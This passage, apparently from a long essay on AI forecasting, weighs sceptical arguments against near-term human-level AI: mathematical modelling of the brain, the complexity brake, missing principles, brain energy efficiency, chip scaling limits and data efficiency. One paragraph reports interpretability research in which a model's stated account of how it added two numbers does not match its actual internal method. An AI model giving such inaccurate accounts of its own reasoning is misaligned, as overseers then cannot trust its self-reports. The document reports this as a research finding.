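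Step 4 may also be false. Rapaport observes that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no known mathematics can model such systems, but they would have to show that no possible mathematics could. He adds that a textbook they cite on complex systems calls such systems "algorithmic". In his remark about calculus, Smith admits that a breakthrough is conceivable, although Landgrebe saw no sign of one coming.

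Engineers can also build things that they cannot model. In *AI without Fear*, Walid Saba gives the example of a program that rewrites itself as it runs. No general method can predict what every such program will do, but anyone can write and run one. Large neural networks are a more familiar example, since their developers cannot predict what the networks will be able to do. According to Simon, training even has several of the seven features, such as parameters that keep changing and behavior that can be chaotic or nearly chaotic.

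Landgrebe and Smith maintain their position in their 2024 answer to critics, *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*. They write that language models lack any sort of intelligence because the models understand neither their prompts nor their replies, and only compute the likeliest sequence of symbols. They may be right about understanding in the sense they intend, but a forecaster cannot infer from this which intellectual jobs such a system will be unable to do.

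## Whether a mind must be understood before it can be built

Landgrebe and Smith think that no mathematics can model a brain. A sceptic can defend the milder view that science could eventually explain the brain, but that this will take a very long time and nobody can build human-level AI until then. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known case for this view in MIT Technology Review in October 2011.

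### The complexity brake

Ray Kurzweil had predicted that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. Allen and Greaves replied that faster computers would not be enough without much smarter software. They argued, in an extract in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), that writing such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which scientists had barely begun to acquire.

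Paul Allen and Mark Greaves expected progress to be slow because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists look deeper into a natural system, they argued, describing it takes more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes their contrast between the brain and a computer with billions of identical transistors. Evolution and experience have refined each of the brain's circuits separately, they write, so understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more". Kling sees the same brake in cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that a new theory sometimes releases the brake, as Newton's did.

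A brake can slow a science without stopping it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, who treats the complexity brake as a case of diminishing returns in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), gives the example of an AI that keeps improving itself, with each improvement half the size of the last. Its intelligence never more than doubles:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

But if the improvements shrink more slowly, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the total eventually passes any level. Allen and Greaves offered no measurements to show which series neuroscience resembles, or how much understanding human-level AI would take. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* similarly objects that slow progress and a long way to go do not show that scientists will miss a particular date.

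Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine within days. In *Kurzweil responds*, he complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book he was attacking. His main scientific objection was that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain, so the brain must repeat a few patterns many times. He thought the cortex contained about a billion similar pattern-recognising units. Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the brain institute that Allen had founded, rejected this picture in a review of Kurzweil's next book. He objected that brains are not made of identical LEGO blocks, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*.

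Kurzweil and Koch could both be partly right. Genes may specify a modest number of cell types and growth rules, and experience may then make every circuit different. In that case a scientist could understand the rules long before understanding the circuits.

Kurzweil's better point was that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". If so, slow progress in neuroscience need not slow AI. According to AI Impacts' outline of their argument, Allen and Greaves had already allowed that engineers might create something equivalent to a brain from scratch. They thought this unlikely by 2045 because AI research was not speeding up and faced a complexity brake of its own. That was a reasonable view of the field in 2011, a year before neural networks began to win image-recognition contests.

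### What builders need to understand

People who say that we must understand the brain may have any of these in mind:

- **The finished brain:** what each cell and connection in an adult brain does, and how.
- **The learning procedure:** the rules by which experience changes the connections.
- **The engineering:** what size of network, what data and what training settings produce a machine that works, whether or not anyone can say why.

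The passage about circuits refined one by one concerns the finished brain, which may be much harder to understand than the learning procedure. Steven Byrnes argues for this in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. One of his examples is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs in a steady rhythm. A programmer can produce a steady rhythm with a single line of code. Biologists have the cluster's full wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but they still cannot fully explain how it works, partly because the same neuron can behave differently in different animals. Byrnes took the biological details from a history of neuroscience and had not checked them himself.

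Byrnes generalises from this that if a circuit in the brain does something useful, people can work out what it does and write ordinary code that does the same, however strange the circuit's own workings are. The lobster example makes this look easier than it is, because a rhythm is simple to describe and program. Holding a conversation is simple to name, but everyone who tried to program it rule by rule failed.

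Knowing the brain's learning procedure could spare engineers the work of tracing what a particular brain has learned. A neuroscientist explaining how one chemist's brain stores the periodic table would have to trace connections that no other brain shares. An engineer who had the chemist's learning procedure could instead have a machine learn chemistry from a textbook. Byrnes believes, much as Cannell does, that the cortex runs one fairly uniform procedure of this kind, which builds a model of the world and uses it to choose rewarding actions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he places inborn reactions. An instinct might help an animal in 500 situations and harm it in 499 others, and then nobody could neatly explain its purpose.

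He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a 100-neuron worm, because any detail of the worm might serve some rare purpose that biologists have never observed. But he calls his view of the cortex a gut feeling without much justification, and he knows that many neuroscientists think their project will take centuries. His essay gives good reasons to think that the learning procedure is simpler than the finished brain, but it does not show that anyone is close to discovering that procedure.

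Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts that Allen and Greaves also used birds as an example, remarking that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. They were right, but the Wright brothers built a plane that flew without having such a diagram.

### Solutions nobody designed

In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used a computer to evolve circuits on a reprogrammable chip. In each round, the computer kept the circuits that best distinguished one tone from another and made altered copies of them. The winning circuit used 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for the job. Some of them did not work as on-off switches, and the circuit behaved differently on other chips of the same model. Thompson fully understood the selection procedure, but he did not try to explain the resulting circuit in his paper.

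Training a neural network is similar in this respect, since nobody decides what any parameter is for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One set of internal calculations estimates the size of the answer, while another works out the last digit exactly. If the answer is somewhere in the nineties and ends in 5, it must be 95. Nobody at Anthropic programmed this method. When the model is asked how it got the answer, its explanation is wrong and describes the method taught in school, carrying the one.

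So these networks can be partly understood. The same researchers found that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, it picks the rhyme before starting the second line. When they suppressed the word it had picked, "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". But their method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and a person needed several hours to make sense of the results for a few dozen words. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), other methods also provide only partial explanations, and of processes simpler than the models' most advanced abilities.

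Engineers have therefore built machines that converse and write working code without the science of cognition that Allen and Greaves said had to come first. Their premise was false for those abilities, but it could still be true of others. Language models learned from trillions of words of human writing, so their builders did not need to understand the thinking that produced it. Learning from text helps less with skills people rarely write down, such as judging which of a laboratory's projects to abandon.

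### Inventions before and after their theory

The history of technology gives mixed support to Allen and Greaves's premise, because some inventions depended on an existing theory but others worked long before anyone could explain them.

| Invention | Working version | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712, Newcomen's mine pump | 1824, Carnot's account of heat engines |
| Vaccination | 1796, Jenner's use of cowpox | From 1890, when researchers found protective substances in blood |
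| Ether anaesthesia | 1846, in a Boston operating theatre | Still incomplete |
| Aspirin | 1899, when Bayer began to sell it | 1971, when John Vane showed how it reduces inflammation |
| Radio | 1895, Marconi's first transmissions | 1865, Maxwell's equations |
| Laser | 1960, Maiman's ruby laser | 1917, Einstein's paper on how light stimulates atoms to emit more light |
| Atomic bomb | 1945, the test in New Mexico | 1939, Meitner and Frisch's explanation of fission |

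Since 1846, doctors have used anaesthetics, which act on the brain, to make patients unconscious and let them wake again, without an agreed theory of consciousness.

The division is not perfectly clean, because most inventors know something about why their device should work. Newcomen could not have explained heat engines, but his pump relied on atmospheric pressure, which scientists had measured in the 1640s.

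What separates the two groups is whether a poor version does anything that its builder can notice and improve. Newcomen's engine wasted about 99% of the heat in its coal, but it pumped water, and later engineers could tell at once whether a change made it pump more. An atomic bomb offers no such path. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If each split causes k more on average, then after n rounds

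splits in round n = kⁿ for each split at the start

With k at 1.1, the hundredth round has nearly 14,000 splits for each one at the start. With k at 0.9, it has about 0.00003, and the reaction has died out. A builder who falls short of the threshold has spent a lot of money on metal that does almost nothing. The Hiroshima bomb used a type of uranium that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and nobody would have built the enormous factories that separated it without a calculation showing that enough of it would explode. Enrico Fermi did approach the threshold step by step in Chicago in 1942, counting neutrons as his team added layers of uranium and graphite, but he needed the theory to know what to count.

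Neural networks have so far developed more like steam engines did. A small language model writes badly, but its developers can score its predictions, change something and score them again. They have made great progress this way without a theory that predicts what a larger network will be able to do. The method would fail if some human ability depended on a component that did nothing useful until it was complete.

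Even if a mind must be understood before it can be built, building one might take only a few years once the theory exists, or it might take decades. The atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission in December 1938, while the laser came 43 years after Einstein's paper on stimulated emission.

### A missing principle

The best remaining version of the argument from mystery is that present methods lack some undiscovered principle, perhaps one that lets people keep learning throughout their lives or learn from few examples. This version does not assume that researchers must first have a science of the brain. The success of language models cannot refute it, because a method can produce much progress and still fall short of human-level AI.

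In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument and asks how large the missing step would have to be. According to Alexander, two prominent critics of language models disagree about this. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning (training networks with many layers) but not language models, while Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to 2017.

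He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a thing that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. His figures fit a common form of the rule:

P(next step within r years) = r ÷ (t + r)

Here t is the number of years since the last step of that size. The formula assumes that today is a random moment between two such steps. Alexander gives figures for the transformer and deep learning, and the formula also applies to multilayer networks, which he dates to 1967.

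| The missing step is as large as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer networks | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

To argue for a delay of many decades, a sceptic therefore has to claim that a very large step is missing. Alexander thinks a missing step that large is unlikely, since the brain is a network of neurons and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. He also expects the wait to be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent building larger systems, and companies already own the data centres that a new method would need.

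These percentages are rough. Lindy's law uses no information about AI except a date, and choosing that date requires judging which discoveries were large. The next big discovery may not be the one that human-level AI needs, or human-level AI may need two. But the sceptic has no better method for estimating the wait, and the fact that nobody knows what is missing is not a reason to choose the bottom row.

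Byrnes agrees with the sceptics that language models will never become human-level AI, but he still expects human-level AI fairly soon. In 2025 he guessed that a different method, closer to how the cortex learns, would arrive in 5 to 25 years. He thinks this method could go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people in two years or less. He expects it to attract little attention or money until it can do things that language models cannot, and by then its inventors will have done most of the hard work. They could also use the huge neuroscience literature to fill in details.

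One objection is that very profitable inventions seldom appear this way, because when many people are searching, somebody usually finds and sells a weak version first. Byrnes concedes that exceptions are rare, and cites wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and perhaps the nuclear chain reaction. Only the chain reaction looks much like his case. Wheeled suitcases, for example, were not the target of billions of dollars a year in research. His forecast of a sudden breakthrough also depends on the missing principle being simple. If people's remaining advantages over AI come from many separate mechanisms, engineers will probably reproduce them one at a time.

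Byrnes also expects language models to be no more than an ordinary research tool in the search, but a recent mathematical proof has made this harder to believe. He had used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that might have a simple solution that nobody can find. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of it found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A conjecture is easier to work on in one way, because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove, and nobody can yet state exactly what a missing principle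 of intelligence would be. But a model that can help to solve a problem that hard might well help to find a new learning method.

The possibility of a missing principle should still lower the probability of human-level AI within five years. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that a principle is missing, and assumes it would be as large an advance as deep learning. The chance that it holds up human-level AI for more than five years is then 0.5 × 76%, or 38%, and the chance that it does so beyond 2040 is about 27%. These figures are a good reason to doubt a confident forecast of 2029, but they give little reason to expect human-level AI to take until the second half of the century.

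## Whether the brain's low energy use matters

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and the largest data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt, which is 50 million times as much. Sceptics infer from figures like these that machines are a very long way from doing what a brain does. The ratio is correct, but it compares one brain with a building that does many jobs for many people.

### Power and work

A watt is one joule per second. It measures how fast something uses energy, while energy efficiency also depends on how much work gets done in that time. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts while answering a million people at once. That is 100 watts per person, five times the brain's 20 watts. But if it takes ten seconds to write a summary that would take a person an hour, it uses 1,000 joules, while the person's brain would use 72,000.

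The energy used for training has to be counted separately, because a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. A data centre that spent 100 days on training at 100 megawatts would use 240 gigawatt-hours. Divided among ten million users, that is 24 kilowatt-hours each, somewhat less than an average American home uses in a day.

The 20-watt figure also leaves out most of the energy a person uses. A brain needs a body, which uses about 100 watts in all, and people need heated rooms and transport as well as food. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each, counting everything from petrol to factory power. But replacing a worker with a machine would not save those 9 kilowatts, because the worker would still use energy.

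### Energy per word and per synapse

Olin-Ammentorp, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compared brains and machines by the work they do. People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute, so a brain uses

20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

The human figure counts all of the brain's energy, including what it uses for seeing, hearing and keeping the body running, because a person can't switch those off while talking. Olin-Ammentorp took public measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia chips and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people.

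But the number of words produced is a poor measure of thought. Many models now write thousands of hidden tokens of reasoning before they answer. At one joule per token, 10,000 hidden tokens take as much energy as a brain uses in about eight minutes. That is less than a person's brain would use on a question that takes an hour, but more than it would use to recall an answer the person already knew. Comparing energy per word gives decent evidence that machines can write fluent text on as little energy as people. It gives much weaker evidence about hard intellectual work, where a poor model's words may be useless however little energy they take.

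Olin-Ammentorp also compared single operations. Neurons fire about 0.7 times a second on average, and each time a neuron fires, it sends a signal across its synapses:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.7 signals per second) ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 to 35 trillion signals per second per watt

Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per second per watt, although some that use 4- or 8-bit numbers reached that level. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion per watt, which makes the brain 2.5 to 25 times as efficient. Olin-Ammentorp thinks the gap could close within a decade. These comparisons count one multiplication on a chip as equal to one signal at a synapse, which Olin-Ammentorp calls "undoubtedly reductive". If imitating a signal takes 100 operations, the top of the range that Carlsmith considered, the brain is 250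 to 2,500 times as efficient as the H100.

### Sharing a machine

Language models use so little energy per word only when a chip works for many users at once, which engineers call batching. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and reading them for a hundred users takes hardly more energy than reading them for one. Olin-Ammentorp's formula is

energy per token ≈ (m × b + k) ÷ b

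Here b is the number of requests the chip handles together, m is the energy for each request's own calculations, and k is the energy for loading the parameters. As b grows, each request's share of k shrinks.

Loading a large model's parameters from memory takes considerable energy. An H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes per second from its main memory and draws 700 watts, so it uses about 0.2 joules per gigabyte. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, spread over more than a dozen chips, and uses them all for every token. Serving one user would take about 210 joules per token, or 420 per word, which is 70 times what a brain uses. If the model served 100 users at once, loading the parameters would take only about 4 joules per word. Many large models reduce this energy further by using only some of their parameters for each token.

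A brain works for one person without this penalty because its synapses store information where they use it. It also has far more storage than any single chip. Olin-Ammentorp estimates 4.7 bits per synapse, or 59 to 590 terabytes for the whole brain, while the largest memory on any of the 170 chips was 288 gigabytes. Engineers get more memory by linking chips together. A modern rack of 72 Nvidia chips holds up to about 20 terabytes and draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so matching the brain's storage would take three to thirty racks and 0.4 to 4 megawatts.

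The brain's advantage here would matter a great deal for a robot that has to carry its own computer. It matters less for intellectual work in a data centre, where an employer can run a thousand AI workers as one batch.

Brains also learn on much less energy. A human body that uses 100 watts for 25 years consumes about 22 megawatt-hours. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body because people learn by moving and sensing, and finds that training a language model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy. The best models are far larger, and training them takes thousands of megawatt-hours. The 240 gigawatt-hours in the earlier example would power 11,000 human bodies for 25 years. Even so, that electricity costs only $24 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the company can copy the result, whereas every new chemist has to learn chemistry from the beginning.

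### How inefficient a machine could be

Human-level AI needs to be nearly as energy-efficient as the brain only if a less efficient machine would cost too much to run. A machine that did a person's intellectual work at the same speed but drew 10,000 times the power of a brain would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. American employers pay about $50 an hour on average for a worker's wages and benefits, so the cost of electricity would not rule the machine out.

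| Power compared with a brain | Power | Electricity per hour | Machines that one gigawatt could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 1 kilowatt | $0.10 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kilowatts | $2 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kilowatts | $20 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 times | 2 megawatts | $200 | 500 |
| 1 million times | 20 megawatts | $2,000 | 50 |
| 50 million times | 1 gigawatt | $100,000 | 1 |

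Electricity for a human-level AI would cost as much as an average worker if the machine used about 25,000 times the brain's power, and as much as a $500-an-hour specialist at 250,000 times. A company that only wanted to show that human-level AI was possible could use much more power. At 50 million times the brain's power, one machine would take up a whole gigawatt data centre and use nearly $900 million of electricity a year, which the largest technology companies could afford. At a billion times, it would need 20 gigawatts, so nobody could run even one.

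Chips cost much more than the electricity they use. An H100 has rented for roughly $2.50 an hour, and it draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. Electricity accounts for 14 cents of the hourly rent, or about 6%. The 200-kilowatt machine would need 143 such chips, so it would cost about $360 an hour. At these prices, a machine that used about 1,400 times the brain's power would cost as much as an average worker. If electricity were the only cost, it could use 25,000 times the brain's power for the same money.

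Estimates of the brain's computing power give a rough idea of what a real machine might need. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and one H100 can reach that at its peak while using about 70 times the brain's power. Reaching the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s estimated from experiments on a simulated neuron would take a thousand chips and cost $2,500 an hour, which is too expensive for most jobs but cheap for a demonstration. Reaching Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ would take a million chips and cost $2.5 million an hour.

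Chips rarely run near their peak speed, so the true costs could be several times higher. Even then, the first human-level machine would be affordable unless it needed about 10²¹ FLOP/s or more, which Carlsmith thought unlikely.

### Is the brain near the limits of physics?

Better chips would make an expensive machine cheaper, but chips may not have much room left to improve. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is close to as efficient as physics allows, and that chips are not far behind.

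He starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy that an ordinary computer can spend on erasing one bit. When a computer resets a memory cell to zero, it loses the record of whether the cell held a 0 or a 1. Physics does not let that information simply vanish, so it passes into the surroundings as heat. The minimum is

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature this gives the 3×10⁻²¹ joules that Carlsmith used to check his estimates. Cannell points out that no useful computer can work at this minimum, because it would be either endlessly slow or wrong half the time. Reliable switching takes about 50 times as much energy.

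Cannell then applies similar reasoning to wires, treating each nanometre of wire or nerve fibre as a device that must use this energy to pass on a bit. By this estimate, the brain's wiring uses about one watt. For the synapses, he assumes that the more precise ones are accurate to about eight bits, which takes around 100,000 charged particles per signal. All the synapses together then use between 0.1 and 1 watt. Since he thinks the brain uses about 10 watts for computing, he concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for an organ of its size. He puts the graphics chips of 2021 within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limit.

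Several of these steps are doubtful. Cannell himself says that signals carried by light use far less energy over long distances, and that many synapses are probably much less precise than eight bits. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reviews a contest to check his work, objects that much of the analysis estimates what it takes to model the brain's mechanisms rather than how efficiently the brain computes. Even if the brain's parts are nearly perfect, it can use them wastefully, as it does in long multiplication.

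If Cannell is right about chips, though, engineers could not fix a very wasteful design by waiting for better hardware. A machine that needed ten million times the brain's power would still need 100,000 times as much after a hundredfold improvement, and its electricity would then cost $200 an hour. Any further savings would have to come from better programs or a different kind of machine.

Cannell expected the first human-level AI to be less wasteful than that. He estimated that a thousand graphics chips of 2021 could run a thousand copies of a brain-sized network, if people knew how to design it. Even one copy would need about a thousand chips, because a single chip had less than a thousandth of the memory required. The system would draw a megawatt, or a kilowatt per copy when running a thousand copies. Cannell estimated that power and cooling would then cost about $2,000 a year for each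 copy.

Kokotajlo replied that $2,000 a year "is nothing" for human-level AI. He thought electricity made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing, which fits the H100's rental price, and that builders would willingly waste electricity if that made chips faster or cheaper. He compared energy efficiency with "cheese efficiency". An AI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese every second would not be viable, but no one chooses a design for how little cheese it uses. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* thought Cannell was wrong about wires but did not think it worth arguing, since electricity would be cheap even for a server that used 1,000 times the brain's power.

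The two men turned out to agree that a billionfold disadvantage in energy would block the first human-level AI and that a hundredfold or thousandfold one would not. Cannell expects energy to matter later, when it limits how quickly AI can grow far beyond people. He even counts the brain's efficiency as a reason to expect AI soon. If 20 watts can power only a limited amount of computing, the brain can't be doing vastly more than current chips do.

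### Are chips about to stop improving?

Tim Dettmers, who made the 10²¹ estimate in 2015, has a newer argument that does not depend on how the brain works. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that chips have almost stopped improving and that AI will soon stop improving as well.

A chip has to move information to the place where it calculates, and this quickly becomes less efficient as the distance grows. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help far less with memory, which is why memory now takes up most of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but they would sit idle waiting for data. Dettmers thinks performance for the money peaked around 2018. Since then manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as cutting the length of numbers from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. He expects improvements in how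 engineers arrange whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers combines this with the claim that each equal step in AI ability takes several times as much computing as the one before. While chips improved exponentially, companies could keep taking these steps without spending exponentially more. Once chips stop improving, spending has to multiply with each step. He therefore expected "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

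Dan Fu, who leads the team at Together AI that writes kernels (the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations), published a reply within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that engineers waste most of the capacity they already have. Large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and chips running models for users often use less than 10%. Fu added that the models people were using had been trained on older hardware, so they were weak evidence of what the newest chips could do.

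NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the company's 4-bit format trains a model with 405 billion parameters 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit numbers do, and runs models up to three times as fast on the same chips, with little loss of accuracy. But Dettmers had already counted 4-bit numbers as the last gain from shortening numbers. Perfect use of every chip would make training five times as fast, and 4-bit numbers would multiply that by 1.9, for a combined gain of at most about 9.5 times. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four or five each year, which would use up Fu's spare capacity in about a year and a half. Fu's reply gives good reason to think that Dettmers's date was too early, but not that chips can keep improving indefinitely.

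The chip analyst Dylan Patel sees more room for improvement. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, kernels and chips together turns a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would require between six and seven full doublings, but Dettmers thinks related ideas usually overlap, so each adds less than the one before.

A year later, the two-year forecast looks too pessimistic, although it runs until December 2027. In January 2026 Nvidia announced its Rubin chips, which by its own figures read memory at 22 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the previous generation and 3.3 for the H100. Dettmers considered memory the hardest part to improve, though he did allow for faster memory and better packaging. Rubin chips also draw more power than their predecessors, so the gain per watt is smaller.

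New chips take time to affect the models people use. Nesov explains in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that at first there are too few of the new chips to serve a larger flagship model to every user, so it makes sense to use the early ones for training.

Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau in AI. No plateau came in 2026. In November, for example, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. Such progress weakens Dettmers's conclusion about AI, since a forecaster who expected abilities to level off along with chips would have been wrong so far. It does not refute his claim about hardware, because some of the progress came from better training methods, and he never said that research would stop.

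His title also claims more than the argument about chips could prove. Dettmers uses "AGI" for a system that can do everything people do, including physical work, and he expects robots to have little impact because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. Even if he is right about robots, a machine could still do nearly all intellectual work. He is enthusiastic about present systems, and wrote in January 2026 that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. When he debated Fu that month on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it.

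One of his comparisons with biology supports the other side. He writes that human brains cannot grow any larger because a pregnant woman's gut could not absorb enough food for her own brain and a bigger one in the womb, and that digital computers are close to similar limits. But a company can add a second building and power line to a data centre, so it can keep increasing its total computing power after individual chips stop improving.

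### One machine or millions

Electricity supply matters much more once people want many human-level AIs. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 3.5 terawatts. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. In 2025 it projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts.

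At Cannell's figure of one kilowatt each, a million AI workers would need a gigawatt, which a single large data centre can already draw. At 20 kilowatts each, they would need 20 gigawatts, more than 40% of what all the world's data centres used in 2024. At 200 kilowatts each, they would need 200 gigawatts, nearly twice what all data centres are projected to use in 2030. The difference between 1 kilowatt and 200 hardly affects whether someone can build the first human-level machine, but it could determine whether such machines do a noticeable share of the world's work within five years or within twenty.

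Cannell was too optimistic when he wrote that people could support billions of AI workers at a kilowatt each without a dramatic increase in the world's power production. One billion would need a terawatt, or more than a quarter of all the electricity people now generate, and more than three billion would need nearly all of it. New power stations and transmission lines often take years to plan and build, and some AI companies have installed their own gas turbines because they could not get a large enough grid connection in time.

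A shortage of power would also force people to choose which work AI does. In a January 2026 post, Dettmers remarks that even an agent able to do everything "cannot do everything at the same time". The owners of a limited supply would probably start with the most valuable jobs, including AI research. If each human-level AI researcher needed 10,000 times the power of a brain, a gigawatt would run 5,000 of them around the clock, and they could work on reducing the power that the next version needs. Cannell thinks that better programs and more brain-like chips could eventually reduce it to about 10 watts each.

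## Whether AI must learn from as little data as people do

Data efficiency is a better reason for scepticism than energy use, because a company can buy more electricity but not records of experience that nobody wrote down. Kokotajlo used data efficiency to show how a sceptic could argue both that human-level AI requires it and that achieving it will take a long time.

Kokotajlo began with a bad version of the argument, in which transformative AI is not near because people learn from far less data than AI does, and a person who learned as inefficiently as AI would be severely disabled. He replied that aeroplanes fly even though a bird that wasted as much energy would soon die.

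The good version, which he based on an argument by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, is that the jobs AI would have to do to transform the world provide little data to learn from. Call centres and lorry driving produce plenty of data, but automating them would not be transformative. Transformative AI would have to do things like run corporations, lead armies, design new chips and write AI theory. People get few attempts at such work, and the conditions keep changing, so by the time a slow learner had enough experience, its skills would be out of date or it would have made many damaging mistakes.

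The good version also gives reasons to expect a delay. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from less data. Networks become more data-efficient as they grow, but if the present trend continues, they will still need more data than people even at hundreds of times their current size. A computer search for better learning methods might have to run for nearly as long as evolution's did. Efficient learning also does not obviously require a network as large as a brain. If engineers cannot achieve it in small networks after decades of work, a few years with large ones may not help.

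Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had made up factual claims that would persuade him if they were true, but he had not checked them, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed to be as energy-efficient as birds, or that it would take a very long time to learn to control them in the air. Both arguments would have been wrong, which is a reason for caution but does not refute the claims about data.

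### How large the gap is

Suppose a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, until the age of 18:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

That is about 280 million tokens. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 130,000 times as many. The AI researcher Charlie O'Neill agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the gap is now about a million-fold. Gu writes in *More learning, less data* that researchers have long known about the gap but ignored it because training on more data worked so well.

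These figures include only words. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. Over 18 years of waking life, two eyes would send about 950 terabytes, more than six times the size of Qwen3's training text. Touch and movement add more data, and a child can choose what to experience next, for example by dropping a cup again to see what happens. But people blind from birth miss nearly all the visual data and still learn to talk, reason and practise law, so vision cannot explain most of the gap.

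Evolution also gives people a head start. A fictional optimist in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) describes the genome as a tiny summary of hundreds of millions of years of learning. The genome is too small to pass on much detailed knowledge, but it can pass on useful assumptions about the world. Language models have a different head start, because the people who wrote their training text had already worked out most of what it explains.

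A model also learns much more than any one person does. It can discuss tax law in Portuguese and correct a chemistry student's homework in Korean. If a model knew as much as a thousand different specialists, a 130,000-fold gap in data would shrink to 130-fold per specialist. This calculation favors the model, because the specialists' knowledge overlaps and a model trained on one specialist's share of the text would not become a specialist in anything.

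It is fairer to compare how much data a person and an AI each need to learn something new after their general education. The forum post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that teenagers who learn to drive in thirty hours have already spent years learning how objects and people move. But a trained language model also has a lot of earlier experience, and according to O'Neill it may still need a thousand attempts per task to learn one new skill. If a person needs ten, the model needs a hundred times as many. That gap is much smaller than a factor of a million, but it is still large enough to matter in a job that offers only a few attempts a year.

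### Experiments with limited data

In late 2021, months after Kokotajlo's essay, Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, a program that learned 26 Atari video games from about two hours of play each. In 2015 a DeepMind program had needed 500 times as much play, about 38 days per game, to reach a similar level. EfficientZero learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to test moves before making them, so it replaces some experience with computation. Its median score was about 110% of that of a human tester who had also practised for about two hours.

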